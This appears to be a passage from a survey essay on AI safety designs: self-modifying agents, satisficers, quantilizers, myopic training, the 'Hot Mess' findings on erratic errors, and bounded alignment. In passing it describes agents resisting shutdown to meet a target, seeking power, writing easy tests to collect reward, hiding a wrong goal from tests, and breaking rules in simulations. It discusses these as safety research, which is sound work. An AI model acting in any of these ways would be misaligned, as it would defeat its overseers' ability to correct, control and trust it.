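An agent with only two actions, worth 1 point and 0 points, can reach the last row. It takes the 1-point action for 44 steps, replacing its policy each time, and then takes the 0-point action forever. At the start, everything from step 45 onwards is worth only 0.097 points, so the plan is within 0.1 of the best and counts as nearly optimal. But at step 45, the agent gives up everything it could still have earned. An agent with a fixed policy can't do this if that policy is within 0.1 of the best in every situation. When the agent can replace its policy, a guarantee about the first policy doesn't cover the later ones.

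Tětek and colleagues compare this imperfection with three others. The table gives the most an agent could lose in each case as a share of the maximum, assuming small errors and γ = 0.9.

| Imperfection | Size of the error | Largest possible loss | Does self-modification make the loss grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices are not quite optimal | 1% of the maximum total | 1% at first, 100% by step 45 | Yes |
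| Utility function is slightly wrong | 0.01 points per step | 2% | No |
| Beliefs about the world are slightly wrong | 1 percentage point per step | 17% | No |
| Discounting is too steep | γ is 0.9 but should be 0.99 | 87% | No |

The last three agents choose perfectly according to their mistaken knowledge, so they never adopt a policy that looks worse to them. Tětek and colleagues conclude that self-modification seems less dangerous for these agents. But a loss that doesn't grow can still be very large. The impatient agent prefers one point at each of the first seven steps and nothing afterwards to nothing for seven steps and one point at every step after that. If the correct γ is 0.99, this choice loses 86 points out of a possible 100. An agent with several imperfections can deteriorate exponentially if one of them is imperfect choice.

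The exponential growth also depends on discounting. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 1% of the maximum, the agent would need about 460 steps to lose everything, instead of 45. The loss would hardly matter to people who cared as little about the distant future as the agent does. But designers often introduce discounting only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and in that case the agent gives little weight to step 45 because of its computational limits.

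Tětek and colleagues make the pessimistic assumptions that the agent can change itself at any time, that nobody corrects it, and that its errors occur where they do the most damage. They say that a real agent may do much better, and the theorem does not estimate how likely the bad case is. But it shows that keeping errors small at each step does not guarantee safety.

One of their inequalities implies that going back to the original policy can lose at most ε in any situation where that policy is still within ε of the best. As a precaution, a designer could therefore keep an unmodified copy of the agent and restore it at intervals, provided the agent can't interfere with the copy.

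### Agents that aim for enough

Designers can also limit an agent on purpose, usually because any measure of success leaves something out and a powerful search may find a solution that exploits the omission. Soares describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that produces an oscillating signal. One resulting circuit had no oscillator of its own. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer.

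An agent that wants only a modest amount has less reason to search for such solutions. Simon's satisficer stops at the first acceptable option, but in AI safety the word usually describes an agent that is content with a certain level of expected utility. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong gives the example of an agent that wants an expected total of nine paperclips. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, it has reached its target. A maximiser would keep making more. Even a maximiser that valued only the first ten might keep recounting them to become slightly more certain.

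Armstrong objects that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser, or build one. If the target is at least nine paperclips, building a maximiser is an acceptable plan because the maximiser would very probably produce that many. The satisficer doesn't have to do this, but its goal gives it no reason not to. This problem arises because the target doesn't determine which plan the agent chooses when several are good enough, and some of those plans may be terrible for reasons the target leaves out.

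A target with an upper limit avoids this particular problem. If the agent wants an expected total between 8 and 11, it has a reason not to build a maximiser, because a maximiser would overshoot. Aspiration-based designs develop this idea. *aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs* describes agents that try to make an expected quantity equal to a target value and have no utility function to maximise. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the approach to several quantities at once.

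In the simplest case, the agent mixes two actions by choosing between them at random. If the target is 7 and the actions have expected results of 4 and 10, choosing each with a probability of one half gives an expected result of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. With many actions, many mixtures usually reach the target, so the designer can add a second rule that picks the mixture with the fewest side effects.

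That second rule then matters a lot, because the target alone permits reckless plans. A gamble with a 1% chance of 700 paperclips and a 99% chance of none also has an expected result of seven paperclips. A moderate target doesn't prevent conflict with people either. If they might switch the agent off before it has made its seven paperclips, stopping them could still help it reach the target.

### Quantilizers

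A quantilizer, a design proposed by Jessica Taylor, limits how unusual an agent's behaviour can be. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of her paper, gives the example of an agent told to win money on the stock market. A maximiser might crash the market, because its utility function counts only the winnings.

The designer first chooses a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action in ordinary behaviour, such as that of human traders. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks at random from that fraction. It chooses each action *a* in the fraction with probability *P*(*a*)/*q*, where *P*(*a*) is the action's ordinary probability. If *q* is 1, the agent imitates the traders. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions that traders sometimes take.

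No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, which limits the expected harm:

expected harm = sum over the top actions of (*P*(*a*)/*q*) × harm(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × ordinary expected harm

A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 causes at most ten times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common trades, and the most profitable one would crash the market. A random trader picks it 0.1% of the time, and a maximiser picks it every time. The quantilizer chooses at random among the best 100 trades, so it picks the dangerous one 1% of the time.

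The designer doesn't need to know which trade is dangerous, or even what the danger is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random choice is probably safe, but an agent that optimises as hard as possible might choose only among bad apples.

In Ortega and Braun's information-theoretic account of bounded rationality, moving from the base distribution to its top fraction *q* takes log₂(1/*q*) bits of information, or about 3.3 bits when *q* is 0.1. So a quantilizer resembles an agent with a small, fixed limit on how much it can improve on its habits. The safety guarantee comes from that limit, so an agent that merely computes slowly doesn't automatically have it.

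The guarantee is weak when ordinary behaviour carries a small risk of disaster. If one ordinary action in 10,000 causes a disaster, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 may cause a disaster once in 1,000 actions. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would cause an average of one disaster a day. People may tolerate the original risk because they act slowly and notice when something is going wrong, but an agent doesn't gain those protections by copying their actions at high speed.

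The multiplier also grows when the agent makes a series of choices. If it quantilizes three choices separately with *q* = 0.1, a harmful sequence can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely. Ranking complete plans instead would keep the multiplier at 10, but the agent would have to evaluate whole plans in advance, which is difficult when the world may change before it finishes.

*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. Records of human behaviour are a natural source for routine work, but they contain few good examples of tasks that people can't do, which are the tasks people most want advanced AI to do. If the designer adds new actions to the distribution, the records provide no evidence of how much harm those actions do.

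Quantilizing doesn't remove the incentive to acquire power, either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers among other decision rules. Money and influence are useful for many goals, so actions that bring them may often rank in the top fraction. The 1/*q* limit still applies, so the danger depends on how likely such actions are under the base distribution.

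Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimisation, arguing that restricting an agent's planning in every situation would reduce its performance too much for the safety gained. It is more favourable to myopic training, in which consequences beyond a short horizon don't affect what the agent learns and an overseer judges whether each step looks sensible. If a programming agent writes tests and then code to pass them, ordinary training may teach it to write easy tests, because they lead to a reward later. Myopic training removes that incentive, but it also prevents the agent from learning useful long-term strategies unless the overseer can recognise their value at each step.

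### Consistent and erratic failure

These proposals mostly address the fear that a powerful system will pursue a wrong goal consistently and competently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested that very intelligent systems might instead be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no consistent goal. His evidence was a survey in which people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models. Entities that one group judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent by another group.

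Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for the same pattern in measured behaviour. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. One that answers 6 half the time and 14 half the time also has an average squared error of 16, but all of it comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1. If a model answers 10 or 14 equally often, its average squared error is 8, half from bias and half from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

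Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. On every task, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

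Harder questions need longer reasoning, so difficulty might explain this pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues divided the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer answers had higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. By contrast, asking a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

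Model size had no uniform effect on how consistent errors were. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point before they learned to reach it reliably.

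Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal it wasn't trained for. In their example, an AI tries to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### What the critics dispute

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects mainly to the word "incoherence". The measure describes what kind of errors a model makes, not how many. A system that almost never failed, and might pursue a goal extremely well, could still have a very high score if its few errors were random. A co-author of the paper agreed that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. The revised version uses "error-incoherence". A commenter on RobertM's essay added that variation can also be deliberate,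 as when a good poker player acts unpredictably.

RobertM also argues that the measurement would miss a deceptive system, because a system that hid a wrong goal until it could act on it would give the intended answers in tests. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that such a system counts as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is correct as a definition, but the bias would show up in the data only after the system had acted, so low bias in tests is weak evidence that no such goal exists.

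*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of shorter and longer answers. It suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. The greater scatter in longer answers would then come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models. The correlation remains, but this objection weakens the claim that long reasoning makes a model erratic.

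Another critique, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the finding but distinguishes three possible causes: the agent loses track of safety information during a long task, never looks for it, or has it but weighs it wrongly. It proposes repeating the failed tasks with the safety information placed just before the decision, and then with a prompt to ask for more information. Failures that persisted after both changes would point to wrong values. The author predicts that lost information explains most of the scatter but hadn't run the test.

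*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that work for long periods, explains that software that shortens an agent's records may delete a safety rule because the rule hasn't yet been relevant. But the survey also describes Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns weren't clearly connected to how full the model's memory was, so a larger memory may not prevent them.

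Errors on long tasks are sometimes consistent rather than scattered. Several of Ling and colleagues' simulated fund managers broke the same rule in almost every trade once they couldn't reach their target lawfully. Hägele and colleagues worry that if the training objective is wrong, such consistent errors will come to dominate as models improve, because a better model pursues the wrong objective more accurately. The tasks they tested had clear right answers, so their results offer little evidence about what happens when the objective is wrong.

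### Is an erratic agent less dangerous?

The answer depends on how many steps the harm requires. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action at random in 1% of its decisions. The chance that it takes 20 in a row is 1 in 10⁴⁰, so it is very unlikely to carry out a long harmful plan by accident. But over 1,000 decisions, it will almost certainly take at least one harmful action, and a single action can do serious harm, such as deleting the only copy of a hospital's records.

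Sohl-Dickstein therefore has a point when he says he would prefer random errors to consistent ones. Copies of an erratic agent are less likely to work towards the same wrong outcome, and an agent that keeps changing direction is less likely to finish a harmful plan. Several commenters on RobertM's essay reply that a capable agent can tolerate some disorder. Large companies often work against themselves and still defeat small, well-organised rivals. AI companies are also trying hard to build agents that can complete long projects, and such an agent is consistent enough to do serious harm over the same period.

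Random and systematic errors need different safeguards. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. The same applies to voting. If three copies of an agent each independently make a mistake 10% of the time, the majority will be wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority will still be wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement may give a supervisor false confidence.

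Voting also takes extra computation and works only before the agent acts. For example, an agent can compare several drafts of an email before sending one, but voting can't reverse the effects of an email already sent. For irreversible actions under time pressure, a simple safety filter is more useful, because it can block an action that would cause measurable harm, whether the agent chose it by mistake or on purpose.

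### Bounded alignment

Some of these failures may be impossible to eliminate. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) argues that people should stop expecting perfect alignment from AGI and settle for a standard modelled on bounded rationality. An agent's behaviour should almost always be acceptable to almost everyone it affects, even if it isn't the best possible. Minai compares this to what people expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

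A robot attendant in a nursing home will meet situations that nobody planned for, so to be useful it needs to act without constant guidance, revise its plans in real time and keep learning. Minai argues that these abilities necessarily give it the capacity to deceive, disobey and cause harm. Continued learning might also erase the good behaviour it started with. Tětek and colleagues describe a more formal version of this danger.

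Designers may still be able to guarantee some limits on a general agent's behavior, even though Minai makes a good case that nobody can anticipate everything it will do. For example, a nursing-home robot that chooses its own words and plans can still have a filter that limits the force of its arm. The comparison with humans also sets an odd ceiling on reliability, since people already expect some machines to be much more reliable than the people they assist. The collision-avoidance system ACAS X would be of little use if it missed the same aircraft that pilots miss.

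The definition also leaves out how bad the exceptions may be. If an AI system makes a million decisions a day and 99.99% of them are acceptable, 100 are not. That might be tolerable if the failures are clumsy replies to customers, but not if they are wrong doses of medicine. Thousands of copies of an AI system may also make the same mistake within minutes, whereas one person's mistake affects a limited number of people before someone notices. A useful version of bounded alignment would therefore need separate limits for different kinds of harm, with hard constraints for irreversible harm.
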